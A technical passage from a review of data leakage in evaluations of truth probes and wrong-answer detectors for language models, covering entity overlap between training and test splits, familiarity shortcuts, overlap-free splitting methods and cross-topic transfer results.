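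The size of the dataset makes 0.97 look more precise than it is. There are only about 200 national capitals, so unless the dataset also includes many regional ones, it must use the same names dozens of times. The 10,000 statements are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if each were about a different city.

Less obvious overlaps can also survive. Azaria and Mitchell's Companies dataset includes statements about the country where a company has its headquarters, such as "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States". A probe trained on Cities and tested on Companies has therefore already seen country names. If a country is more often the correct answer in both datasets, a cue learned from one will work in the other, even though the datasets cover different subjects.

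### Keeping people together in ScientistQA

The most direct measurements of entity leakage come from detectors of wrong answers. In the ScientistQA dataset, a language model chooses between two scientists using clues about their awards, education, field and positions, and the same people appear in several questions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors under two splits, one that kept all questions about a person together and one that assigned questions at random.

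One detector is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that takes as input a middle-layer activation from the end of the model's answer. It is similar to a truth probe, except that its label is whether the model answered correctly.

The other detector measures how the model's preference between the two candidates changes when parts of the question are missing:

1. It blanks out two words at a time, by replacing their input vectors with an average vector, and records how much the preference changes.
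2. It deletes the two words with the largest effect and repeats the first step on the shorter question.
3. It passes the changes, together with some compressed activations, to a logistic regression.

Both detectors were tested on the full set and on a subset of questions for which a separate check had shown that the model knew the relevant facts. The table gives their AUROCs:

| Model and questions | MLP, people together | MLP, random split | Perturbation, people together | Perturbation, random split |
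|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Llama, all | 0.626 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Mistral, all | 0.585 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.789 |
| Qwen, known facts | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |
| Qwen, all | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.720 | 0.768 |

The random split raises the MLP's AUROC by 0.14 to 0.22 and the perturbation detector's by only 0.01 to 0.05. It can also change which detector looks better. For Mistral on known facts, the MLP leads by 0.021 under the random split but trails by 0.143 when all examples about a person are kept on the same side of the split. A researcher who used only the random split would therefore choose the detector that is much worse on new people.

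The exact figures are uncertain because the text and table in the paper's appendix don't match. The text gives the MLP's grouped scores on Llama as 0.730 on known facts and 0.646 on all questions, but the table gives 0.765 and 0.626. The text also says this comparison was not completed for Mistral or Qwen, although the table includes results for both. The gain on Llama is large in either version (0.174 and 0.164 in the text, 0.139 and 0.182 in the table). The Mistral and Qwen results call for more caution until the contradiction is resolved.

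Tong and colleagues also changed the evaluation procedure along with the split. The grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation, and the random scores come from single held-out sets. This difference probably explains little of the MLP's gain, because the MLP trained on less data with the random split (70% of the questions, compared with about 80% under cross-validation). The perturbation detector's score also barely changed after a similar change of procedure.

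Under a random split, almost all the people in the test set also appear in the training set. Llama's subset of known facts has 1,077 questions in 335 groups of people, or about three questions per group. If a person has three questions and one is in the test set, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of the other two is among the 70% used for training.

These results do not show how the MLP uses the overlap. It may learn which people the model tends to answer questions about correctly. It may also learn the names of correct answers, because the activation it takes as input comes from the end of the model's answer. If the same scientist is the right choice in several questions, an answer with that name is likely to be correct. The perturbation detector has less opportunity to memorise names, since its activations are compressed to 80 numbers and much of its other input is changes in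 preference.

One way to measure the capacity to memorise is to give all of a person's questions the same random label, chosen separately for each person, and retrain the detector under the random split. Only the person's identity would predict this label, so any AUROC reliably above 0.5 would have to come from it.

### Paired statements from Wikidata

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a much larger truth dataset that guards against some of these cues. It has 1,151,844 statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, covering 37 relations such as birthplace, spouse and military branch. In these relations, a subject usually has a single correct object, so a statement that gives a different object is very likely to be false.

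Each subject appears in two statements with the same template, one with the correct object and one with an object that is correct for a different subject in the same relation. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces the army with the Marine Corps, in which another subject served.

The pairing removes the subject cue, because every subject has one true and one false statement. It also ensures that every false object is true of something, so a probe cannot detect false statements from objects that never occur in true ones. But this rule alone does not ensure that each object appears equally often in true and false statements. If Wu and Wei picked the other subject at random, common objects would be underrepresented in false statements, as in the country example. They dropped one relation because they could find false objects for only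 758 of its 1,657 subjects. A dominant object would cause this shortage if the construction limited how often each object could be reused.

Spelling can also reveal whether a statement is true. Wu and Wei removed facts whose subject and object share a word, but near matches remain. In one test pair, the given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi in the true statement and Angelo in the false one. A classifier given one statement at a time had an AUROC of 0.85 on the given-name relation and 0.61 on the "subclass of" relation. Wu and Wei kept both relations in the test set.

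The dataset is split by relation, so all the statements about given names, for example, are on the same side. The same entity can still appear on both sides. A person can appear in a training statement about a birthplace and a test statement about a spouse. Countries are likely to appear on both sides too, because separate relations cover citizenship, location and country of origin.

Some of the relations express nearly the same fact. The 37 templates include both "X follows Y" and "X is followed by Y", so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a training fact can reappear in the test set with its names reversed. The language of a work and its original language are also separate relations. The second is in the test set, with statements such as "The original language of Kahin Aar Kahin Paar is Hindi". If the first is in the training set, the same film and language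 may appear there too.

However, memorised subjects cannot explain most of the results. Wu and Wei tested a probe that reads all layers of Qwen2.5-72B on 36,000 statements. According to their fitted curve, training on only 240 labelled statements gives an AUROC of about 0.72, halfway from chance to the probe's best score. Those 240 statements can contain at most 240 subjects, so the probe must have learned something that applies to other names. It could still have picked up a cue from a few very common objects.

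### Memorised labels and the model's own knowledge

A truth probe is supposed to use what the language model learned about an entity in its own training. If the model learned that Sevastopol is in Ukraine and its activations reflect this, a probe that reads this information from them is working as intended. Leakage occurs when the information comes from the probe's labels, for example when the probe's weights encode that statements about a particular scientist were usually labelled "correct".

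*IRC-Bench* (2026) makes the same distinction for a different task, in which a model has to identify an entity from clues in a first-person reminiscence. Its training, development and test sets have no entities in common. But the paper does not count it as a leak if a test entity appeared in a language model's pretraining data, because the task requires knowledge of entities. The split is meant to stop models from learning patterns specific to the benchmark.

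The practical test of a truth probe is whether it works on entities that had no labels in its training data. Splitting the data by entity tests this fairly, because the probe cannot rely on memorized labels for the test entities and the language model's knowledge is unchanged. In ScientistQA, the language model's knowledge was the same under both splits, and the main difference was whether the detector had been trained on labels for the people in the test set.

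### Familiarity in place of truth

Splitting the data by entity cannot reveal reliance on a cue that carries over to new entities. One such cue is how familiar a name is to the language model. Models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones, so a detector of wrong answers can do well by recognising obscurity, even if it has never seen the test names before.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this by having models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They called a wrong answer an associated error if the model reached it through a strong link with the subject, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. An unassociated error has little to do with the subject, as when a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland.

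To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, they stopped the model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues then trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error, with 1,000 examples of each class. For comparison, they used a score that contains no activations, the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page:

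| Detector | LLaMA, unassociated errors | LLaMA, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Page views alone achieve AUROCs close to the probes' on unassociated errors but are no better than chance on associated ones. The probes also do much worse on associated errors, even though they were trained on such errors. This is good evidence that much of their success comes from detecting whether the model recalls something about the subject, as Cheang and colleagues conclude.

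The split by popularity explains why page views work so well. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and only 5% were correct. Among the most-viewed, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors made up only 16% of all errors, so a single overall score can hide poor performance on them. Weighting LLaMA's last-token AUROCs for the two error types by their share of errors gives an average of 0.89, even though the AUROC for associated errors is only 0.69.

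The probes still beat page views on associated errors, by 0.21 on LLaMA and 0.11 on Mistral at the last token. A truth signal could explain this gap, but so could the way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. If about half the correct answers fall below that average, and the rest are distributed like the associated errors, a detector that measured only dependence on the subject would have an AUROC of 0.75. The sorting also makes unassociated errors easier to recognise, since all of them fall below the average.

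Tong and colleagues found independent evidence that strong associations accompany both correct and wrong answers. In ScientistQA, they blanked out a clue, such as an award, and measured how much the model's preference between the two candidates changed. The average effect was 0.453 for wrong answers and 0.500 for correct ones.

They also showed that how often an association appears in training can shift a model's answers. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three small models further on sentences about them, varying how often each person appeared with a particular institution. In the test questions, both people's biographies mentioned the institution, so the mention gave no reason to prefer either person. The models still leaned towards the person they had seen with it more often. When exposure went from equal to most unequal, this lean rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002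 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2 and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3.

These studies are about answers that a model generates, and their results apply only partly to probes of statement truth. When each city has one true and one false statement, familiarity with the city cannot predict the label, but familiarity with the country still can. In the three-country example, true statements name the largest country more often, and a probe could learn that statements naming well-known countries tend to be true. This cue would also work on countries absent from the training data, so holding out countries would not reveal it.

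Invented names create a stronger version of the same problem. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* both add statements about made-up entities. The second paper labels these statements "Neither" rather than true or false. A probe can then identify that class by detecting names the language model doesn't recognise, rather than the lack of a truth value. This does not affect the comparison between true and false statements, all of which use real names. The first paper also varies the familiarity of its real cities by taking the 700 largest and 700 chosen at random from the rest, so probes can be scored separately on well-known and obscure cities.

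Association between the subject and the object is a harder shortcut to rule out. In most truth-probe datasets, the object in a false statement comes from another row, so it usually has no special link to the subject. A probe that detects only whether two names are associated will therefore score almost as well as one that detects truth. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would distinguish the two probes, because the names are associated but the statement is false. A dataset needs many false statements like this before a high score is evidence that a probe detects more than association.

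## How to split statements without overlap

A split can stop memorised labels from affecting the test score, depending on which statements it keeps together in the training or test set. With any split, a probe can still use a cue that works on new names, such as familiarity.

### What a split can hold out

The table lists the units that researchers can keep on one side of a split. A relation, such as birthplace, may have one template or several.

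| Unit kept together | Shortcut it removes | What can still be on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Recall of an identical sentence | The other statement about the same city, and every name and template |
| True-false pair | Labels learned from a near-copy | The same subject in another pair, and every object |
| Subject | The usual label of a city or person | Countries and other objects |
| Object | The usual label of a country | Cities whose false statement names a country on the other side |
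| Template | Features that match truth in only one sentence form | The same facts in other words |
| Relation | An answer that is common for one kind of fact | The same people and places in other kinds of fact |
| Topic | The facts and vocabulary of one subject area | Names that occur in several topics, and features such as *y*·*p* |
| Dataset | Quirks of one dataset's construction | Quirks that both datasets share, and items copied from one to the other |

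A split that holds out one kind of unit, such as cities, may not hold out another, such as countries. If a researcher holds out a random 20% of the cities, even a country with only three cities in the dataset has a 99% chance of having at least one in the training set (1 − 0.2³). If the probe has learned that statements naming a certain country are usually true, this will still help it on the test cities.

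Splitting by the country named in the statement instead can put the same city in both the training and test sets, with opposite labels. If Iraq is assigned to the training set and China to the test set, the probe trains on "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" and is tested on "The city of Baghdad is in China".

Even the true-false pair can be too small a unit to split on. Wu and Wei turned 71,708 of their Wikidata pairs into short conversations in which a user makes the claim and the assistant agrees. Each pair appears in ten formats, so each fact has 20 conversations. Wu and Wei kept all 20 on the same side of the split as the fact's relation. They also wrote one template per relation, so holding out a relation holds out its template too.

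Older research on word pairs suggests that a partial split can leave substantial leakage. In hypernymy detection, a probe must decide whether one word names a broader category that includes the other, as "bird" includes "robin". Each item is a pair with a yes-or-no label, much like a statement about a city and a country. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues with probes on BERT, an early language model. Accuracy was above 0.90 when the broader word was new but the narrower one had appeared in training. When both words were new, it was below 0.60, close to chance.

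### Statements as links

To keep both subjects and objects apart, it helps to treat each statement as a link between two names. If a city is in the test set, every statement about it must be there too, along with every other statement that names the same countries, and so on. A split with no shared names therefore has to keep each connected group of names in the same set.

This is easy with true statements alone. Each city has one country, so the links form a separate cluster around each country. False statements join the clusters:

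| City | True statement names | False statement names |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | Japan |
| Tokyo | Japan | Kenya |
| Nairobi | Kenya | Peru |
| Lima | Peru | France |

Paris now connects France with Japan, Tokyo connects Japan with Kenya, and Nairobi connects Kenya with Peru. All eight names are in one group, so the statements cannot be split without overlap.

The same thing happens in larger datasets. Each false statement links two countries roughly at random. In a random network, one large group starts to form once the number of links exceeds half the number of members. With 100 countries, this takes about 50 false statements, and a dataset of cities usually has hundreds. If the dataset covers several relations, true statements also connect groups, because they link the same person to a birthplace, a spouse and an employer.

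### Discarding the statements that cross

One remedy is to divide the names between training and test anyway and discard every statement with one name on each side. Suppose a researcher assigns 80% of the subjects to training at random, and independently does the same with the objects. On average, both names are then on the training side for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of statements and on the test side for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the researcher discards the other 32%.

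This mainly affects the test set, which has only 4% of the statements instead of 20%. The test set is also no longer balanced, because a statement keeps its partner only if the partner's country is also in the test set, and four in five statements lose theirs. Keeping only complete pairs would restore the balance but leave 0.2³ = 0.8% of the pairs for testing, or about six pairs from 800 cities.

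Hypernymy research lost similar amounts of data. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) describes an earlier split with no shared words that discarded around half of the pairs and divided the rest equally, as expected when words are assigned independently to the two sides with equal probability. The paper's own split had a ratio of roughly 90/10 and discarded only around 30%. Its supervised methods did not do dramatically worse on new words, but those in the earlier study did, with much less training data. A fall in score under a strict split can therefore come partly from the smaller training set. To measure the effect of overlap alone, a researcher should compare the strict split with a random split cut to the same size.

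Dividing the names with an algorithm instead of at random can keep more of the data. *RankAlign* (2025) treated each word pair as a link between two words and used the Kernighan–Lin algorithm to look for a division that few links cross. This left 2,676 pairs for training and 419 for testing, about 77% of the 4,000 in the paper's random split. An independent random division with the same ratio of training to test pairs would keep about 59%. However, the test names are no longer a random sample, since the algorithm tends to put names that occur together on the same side.

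Cross-validation can also make up for a small test set. Cao and colleagues divide their words into four groups. For each fold, they test on pairs with both words in one group and train on pairs with neither word in that group. If the groups are random and equal in size, each fold uses 56% of the pairs for training and 6% for testing, so the four folds together test only a quarter of the pairs. They repeat the procedure ten times, which would test about 94% of the pairs at least once if they draw new groups each time.

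They also treat "body" and "bodies" as one word and split a single list of words, because most words occur in both positions. Similarly, truth datasets should treat "USA" and "United States" as one name and split a single list of names, because a person who is the subject of one statement may be the spouse in another.

*Instantiation* (2018) keeps every test pair. It divides the test set into many small folds and, for each fold, removes every training and validation pair that shares a member with it. This works well if names recur rarely, but in the cities dataset, a single test statement about China would require removing every training statement that names China. Using small folds also requires fitting many probes, but a linear probe is quick to fit once the activations are available.

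### Dividing the objects first

A researcher who can write new false statements doesn't need to discard anything. If each subject has one correct object, the procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the countries into a training side and a test side, aiming for the desired number of cities on each.
2. Put each city on the side of its own country.
3. Draw each city's false country from the other countries on the same side.

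No statement pairs a city from the training set with a country from the test set, or the reverse, so every city keeps both its true and its false statement. For cross-validation, the researcher can divide the countries into five groups and draw each false country from the city's own group. Any group can then be the test set without further changes.

The drawback is that each group has fewer countries to draw from. If five groups each contain 20% of the cities, a country with more than 10% of all the cities makes up more than half of its group. That country then can't appear equally often in true and false statements, even if it could in the undivided dataset.

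The countries should also be divided at random rather than by region. If a group contained only East African countries, a false statement might place Nairobi in Uganda. Such statements usefully test whether a probe can tell truth from association, but the scores would not be comparable with those from a random division.

The procedure doesn't work if subjects have objects in several relations. If a person was born in Iraq and is a citizen of France, both countries have to go in the same split. A reasonable compromise is to hold out people and let countries recur across splits, provided that each country appears equally often in true and false statements within each relation.

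### Near-copies with opposite labels

A random split can produce scores far below chance if it separates true-false pairs. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect conflict between a passage and what the language model learned in training, rather than whether a statement is true. The 852 training examples came in pairs: a passage with the original answer, and a copy with that answer replaced by a different name. The two versions had opposite labels, and Yen's original random split put many of them on opposite sides. Accuracy at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.244 with that split and 0.56 when Yen kept each pair together.

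If the random split was 80/20, about 80% of the test items had their partner in training. Assuming the probe's accuracy was 0.56 on the other test items, it was right on only about 17% of those whose partner was in training.

A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose the two members of a pair have activations *e* + *g* and *e* − *g*, with labels +1 and −1, where *e* is what they share, such as the passage, and *g* is the difference the probe should learn. Suppose also that *e* is at right angles to *g* and to the *e* of every other pair, roughly as we would expect of random directions in thousands of dimensions. We train a difference-of-averages probe on *N* activations, half with each label.

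If both members of a pair are in the training set, *e* cancels out. If only one is, its *e* stays in the probe's weights, along with that member's label. For a test item with label *y* whose partner is in training, the score is then proportional to

*y* · (*N*|*g*|² − |*e*|²)

The probe gets this item wrong if |*e*|² is larger than *N*|*g*|². With 680 training items, this happens when *e* is more than about 26 times as long as *g*. It is most likely in layers where the difference between the labels is still small.

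If the two items had the same label instead, the minus sign would become a plus. The overlap would then raise the score, even if *g* were zero and the probe had nothing general to learn. This may have happened in ScientistQA, where Tong and colleagues got much higher scores for one detector when questions about the same person were on both sides of the split.

Leakage therefore makes test accuracy unreliable for choosing the best layer. A layer that strongly represents the content shared by training and test statements scores worse if their labels are opposite and better if their labels match. Neither effect shows how well a probe from that layer will work on new examples.

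In Yen's study, the leak may not have changed the choice of layer. Layer 20 did best on the random split, and when pairs stayed together its accuracy was 0.88, still about the best of any layer. But it did poorly on the task Yen wanted the probe for. The model had extracted claims from biographies with an altered year, sometimes restoring the true year and sometimes copying the altered one. The probe separated these two kinds of claim with an AUROC of only 0.63 at layer 20, compared with 0.98 at layer 28, although layer 28 had a lower accuracy (0.82) on the original data. The layer 28 result needs caution because the middle 95% of random directions there scored from 0.09 to 0.91, and whether the probe beat them by a statistically significant margin depended on how Yen drew them. A split without overlap can find the best layer for new examples of the same kind, but another layer may be better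 for a different kind.

### When grouping changes little

Keeping related items together when splitting the data sometimes barely changes a probe's score. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 multi-step arithmetic problems and planted errors in earlier steps of some versions. They trained probes to detect these errors, which is a different task from judging statements. In five model configurations, the AUROC was between 0.991 and 0.997 with ordinary cross-validation, and keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed it by at most 0.003.

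There are two likely reasons. Each problem appears both with and without an error, so recognising the problem doesn't reveal the label. The scores were also so close to 1 that a leak could hardly have raised them.

Goel and colleagues held out 20% of their 500 problems, which tests only whether their probes had memorised problems. The problems come from twelve templates, and the same templates appear in the training and test sets, so this split can't support their conclusion that the probes hadn't memorised templates either. Their test on new kinds of error is stronger evidence against reliance on surface features. They trained the probes on four kinds of error, such as results that were off by one or ten times too large, and tested them on another kind. The AUROC was above 0.91 in every case.

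*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector used to classify whether a described case breaks a written rule. About 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case. The average AUROC was 0.956 on all test cases and 0.962 on those whose rule did not appear in the training set.

The 0.962 figure depends partly on very small samples. Of the 19 domains with enough data, eight had no more than 30 cases left and an AUROC of exactly 1. In the other eleven, the score held steady or rose in five and fell in six, as one would expect if the overlap made no difference. The one large fall, from 0.909 to 0.731, was in fundamental rights, where only 31 cases remained, too few to distinguish a leak from chance.

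Shared rules mattered so little because the detector hardly used them. In another experiment, Sadhu and colleagues removed the rule from the text and refitted the detector, and the AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. Overlap can raise a score only if the shared item predicts the label and the probe responds to it. If a grouped split leaves the score unchanged, that therefore suggests only that overlap in the held-out unit was not inflating the score on that dataset.

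### When overlap should count against a score

Overlap is not always a flaw in a test. *HyperLex* (2016), a set of word pairs for a similar task, has both a random split and a split with no shared words. It cites Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan's argument that the random split is closer to ordinary use, where most new pairs combine words that a system has already seen separately.

The same argument applies to some uses of a truth probe. If a probe checks a chatbot's answers, those answers will often mention countries from the probe's training data, but many of the people they mention will be new. A test that holds out people and lets countries recur would match that use. Even a random split might be fair for a filter that only handles questions about a fixed list of scientists.

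However, what the probe has learned about a name must also hold when the probe is used, and a random split does not test this, because it rewards any cue that works within the dataset. Some cues are useful elsewhere. For example, if a language model really is unreliable about a particular scientist, that information can help a filter for that model. But if "China" is more common in true statements only because of how a researcher drew the false ones, the cue will be useless outside the dataset.

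A researcher who claims that a probe detects truth in general needs to test it on statements in which both names are new. The researcher can also report separate scores for statements with two, one and no new names, so readers can choose the score closest to their own use.

### Choosing settings inside the training groups

The validation set, like the test set, needs names that do not appear in the training set. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, used a validation set to choose their settings. When it shared words with the training set, the settings that did best on it favoured memorisation and did worse on the new words in the test set. Shwartz et al. therefore gave the training, test and validation sets separate vocabularies, with 20,335, 6,610 and 1,350 pairs respectively.

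A truth probe has many settings to choose. For their single-layer probe, Wu and Wei compared activations from five depths on most models and eight strengths of the penalty on large weights, which makes 40 combinations. A nested procedure keeps the test groups out of this choice:

1. Set aside one group of names as the test set.
2. Divide the remaining names again in the same way, to get inner training and validation sets.
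3. For each combination of settings, fit the preprocessing and the probe on the inner training set and score them on the validation set.
4. Choose the combination with the best average validation score and refit it on everything outside the test group.
5. Score the test group once, then repeat the procedure with the next group.

With five test groups, four inner divisions and 40 combinations, this takes 800 fits plus five final ones. The language model has to process each statement only once.

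Preprocessing includes subtracting an average activation, rescaling, and compressing activations to fewer numbers. If the averages include test statements, the test set has influenced the probe. Fitting the preprocessing on training data alone avoids this but does not remove entity leakage. Tong and colleagues did this in their random split of ScientistQA, but the same people still appeared in both the training and test sets.

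Sadhu and colleagues used a simpler alternative, splitting the pairs into four sets. They used 40% to fit the detector, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the cut-off and 20% to test the detector. No text appeared in more than one set.

They also measured how much choosing the best layer raises AUROC by itself. They used the same search to choose a layer for each of several random directions, which involve no training. On Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and on a set of film reviews, these directions had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.51 without the search. Noise from a small validation set does not fully explain the increase, because the figure for the film reviews was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs. A random direction may happen to separate the labels in one of many layers, and the search finds that layer. A probe's score should therefore be compared with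 that of random directions after the same search, as well as with 0.5.

### Measuring the overlap that remains

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, proposed a simple measure of overlap. For each test item, they find the most similar training item by the cosine similarity of word counts, leaving out common words such as "the". They then average these similarities over the test set and report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

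The AIMed dataset contains sentences about interactions between proteins. A random split had an overlap of 96.95, while a split by source document had an overlap of 67.14. All three models had an F1, a score that combines precision and recall, more than 10 points lower with the document split. The best model's F1 fell from 77.9 to 64.4. A neutral label replaced each protein's name, so the leak must have come from the rest of the text.

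Elangovan and colleagues also grouped test items by their similarity to the training set and measured accuracy in each group. On a set of film reviews, accuracy was 85.0% in the least similar group and 96.8% in the most similar. However, these two groups contained only 1.1% and 3.5% of the test items, and accuracy did not rise steadily with similarity.

Word overlap is less informative for templated statements. Removing common words reduces "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" to "city Sevastopol Ukraine". This has a similarity of 67 to a statement about another city in Ukraine, 67 to one that places Sevastopol in Peru, and 33 to one with a different city and country. Even a split with no shared names would therefore have an overlap of 33, and a shared city gets the same score as a shared country.

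A more useful check is to count the test statements whose subject, object or subject-object pair also occurs in training. These counts should compare names, not row numbers. In one of Wu and Wei's other datasets, which contains harmful and harmless requests, more than 2,800 requests occurred more than once in the source pairs. Wu and Wei compared the text of the requests across the split and had to remove one training pair.

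The counts measure how much overlap there is, and a lookup rule can measure whether that overlap predicts the label. The rule scores each test statement by the fraction of training statements about the same subject that are true, or 0.5 if the subject is new. A second version does the same for objects. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that memorised labels could raise a probe's score, and one well below 0.5 means they could lower it. For a dataset with one true and one false statement per city, the subject rule would have an AUROC of about 0.02 under a random 80/20 split. If the split kept each city's statements together, every test statement would score 0.5, so the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

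## Results on held-out topics and datasets

Training and test statements with no names in common may still share a topic, a template and a method of construction. Holding out a whole topic or dataset changes several of these at once, which makes the test harder for the probe and the result harder to interpret. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) ranks such tests by their distance from the training data. In the nearest test, the probe trains on a mixture of datasets with one left out. In the next, it trains on only one other dataset for the same task, and in the furthest, it trains only on different tasks.

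### Five topics for training, one for testing

Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 statements on six topics. They trained a probe on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this with each topic held out. They wanted to keep the probe from passing the test by learning a topic's facts from the labels, so that it would have to read what the language model itself "believes" about a statement.

The table gives each model's accuracy at the best of five layers. The baseline is BERT, an older and much smaller language model, with the same kind of classifier.

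| Held-out topic | Statements | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Companies | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Inventions | 876 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Average | | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The BERT classifier had access to the wording and the names, so its low score suggests that few simple cues carry over from one topic to another. It scored only 0.54 on Cities and 0.55 on Companies, OPT's two best topics, although it could have learned a country cue shared by the two. This makes it less likely that such a cue carried over between them. The classifier's scores are not evidence about cues within a topic, because it too was tested only on topics it had not seen.

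Azaria and Mitchell suspect that accuracy with OPT was higher on cities and companies because its training data covered them more than animals and elements. They can't confirm this because they don't report how well a probe does when it is trained and tested on the same topic. Without that score, 0.61 on Animals could mean that the probe transferred badly or that OPT holds little information about animals. They report 86.4% accuracy on the training statements, but this doesn't show how well the probe could do on new ones, because the classifier can partly memorize labels. It fit 62.5% of its training labels even when they were randomly shuffled.

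At the best layer, probes trained on all six topics had an accuracy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.76 on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. The probes labelled about 70% of these sentences true, when only 48.6% were, and a higher cut-off raised the accuracy to 0.71. Layer 20, which was best on the six topics, was not the best here.

### More plausible false statements

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated this experiment and got almost the same averages, 0.71 for OPT and 0.83 for Llama. They then objected that many of the false statements are absurd, such as the claim that a zebra gets around by flying, and that a language model would rarely produce them.

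To make the false statements more plausible, they used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a sentence probable. Their procedure works like this:

1. Put every possible value into the template, for example every chemical symbol into "Tantalum has the symbol …".
2. Compute the model's perplexity for each sentence.
3. Keep the fact only if the true sentence is among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, as a sign that the model knows it.
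4. Draw a false sentence from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring the most probable.

For tantalum, this replaced the false symbol "Cs" with "Tm". They left out scientific facts, which had not come from a table, and statements with only two possible values, such as whether a name belongs to a city or a country. About 1,600 statements remained for each model, compared with 5,472 in the original five topics.

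Probes trained on the original statements had an average accuracy of 0.74 on the new ones for Llama and 0.65 for OPT, at the layer that had previously worked best for each model. On the original versions of the same five topics, the reproduced averages were 0.83 and 0.72. The drop varied widely by topic. For Llama, accuracy hardly changed on Cities (0.92 to 0.89) but fell from 0.79 to 0.58 on Animals. Only 116 statements about animals were left, so 0.58 is not clearly better than guessing. Training on the new statements instead of the originals raised Llama's average to 0.77 and left OPT's at about 0.64.

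Servedio and colleagues conclude that the probes generalize to more plausible statements, which seems right for Llama. The Llama result is also good evidence that likelihood doesn't explain the probes' accuracy, because the false statements were about as probable as the true ones, and often more so. A probe following likelihood alone should have scored no better than chance.

However, the new statements may have their own cue. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave certain values a low perplexity regardless of the subject, so those values would appear more often in false statements than in true ones. Holding out a topic removes most of this cue, but some remains because countries appear in more than one topic.

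The results were much worse on sentences that the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer each TriviaQA question ten times in full sentences, and another language model, GPT-4o mini, marked the answers. The researchers kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, which left about 5,000 sentences per model. TriviaQA's questions come from 14 quiz websites, so they trained each probe on sentences from 13 of them and tested it on the remaining one. The average accuracy at the best layer was 0.59 for Llama and 0.58 for OPT, and adjusting the cut-off did not help.

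The low scores are more likely due to the selection of questions than to a failure to transfer. All 14 websites ask general trivia questions, and the training and test sentences had the same format, so this was one of the easier shifts in this section. Servedio and colleagues assumed that a model that answers the same question both correctly and incorrectly knows the answer but sometimes hallucinates. It might equally be guessing between two names. Llama's answers to a question about Guinevere's husband, for example, included both Arthur and Lancelot. If the model is guessing, its activations may contain no truth signal for a probe to find. Any mistakes GPT-4o mini made in marking the answers would lower the scores further.

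### Transfer between whole datasets

The topics in Azaria and Mitchell's data share an author and a style, so transfer between datasets from different sources is a stricter test. Published results on this kind of transfer seem to contradict each other.

A 2024 comparison of eight ways to fit a linear probe, on 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat, produced one of the more optimistic results. Each probe was scored on the datasets it wasn't trained on by "recovered accuracy", the probe's accuracy as a share of the best accuracy found for that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best, a difference-of-averages probe trained on questions about the category of an encyclopedia article, recovered 93% on average.

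These percentages overstate how well the probe transfers because guessing also recovers much of the best probe's accuracy. On a two-choice dataset where the best probe reaches 62.5%, a coin toss recovers 80% of that accuracy. Where the best probe reaches 90%, a coin toss still recovers 56%. The probe with the best transfer was also picked from about 1,440 using these same datasets, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a nineteenth dataset. The datasets fell into three clusters according to the earlier paper they came from, and each paper had its own prompt format, so format may matter as much as subject.

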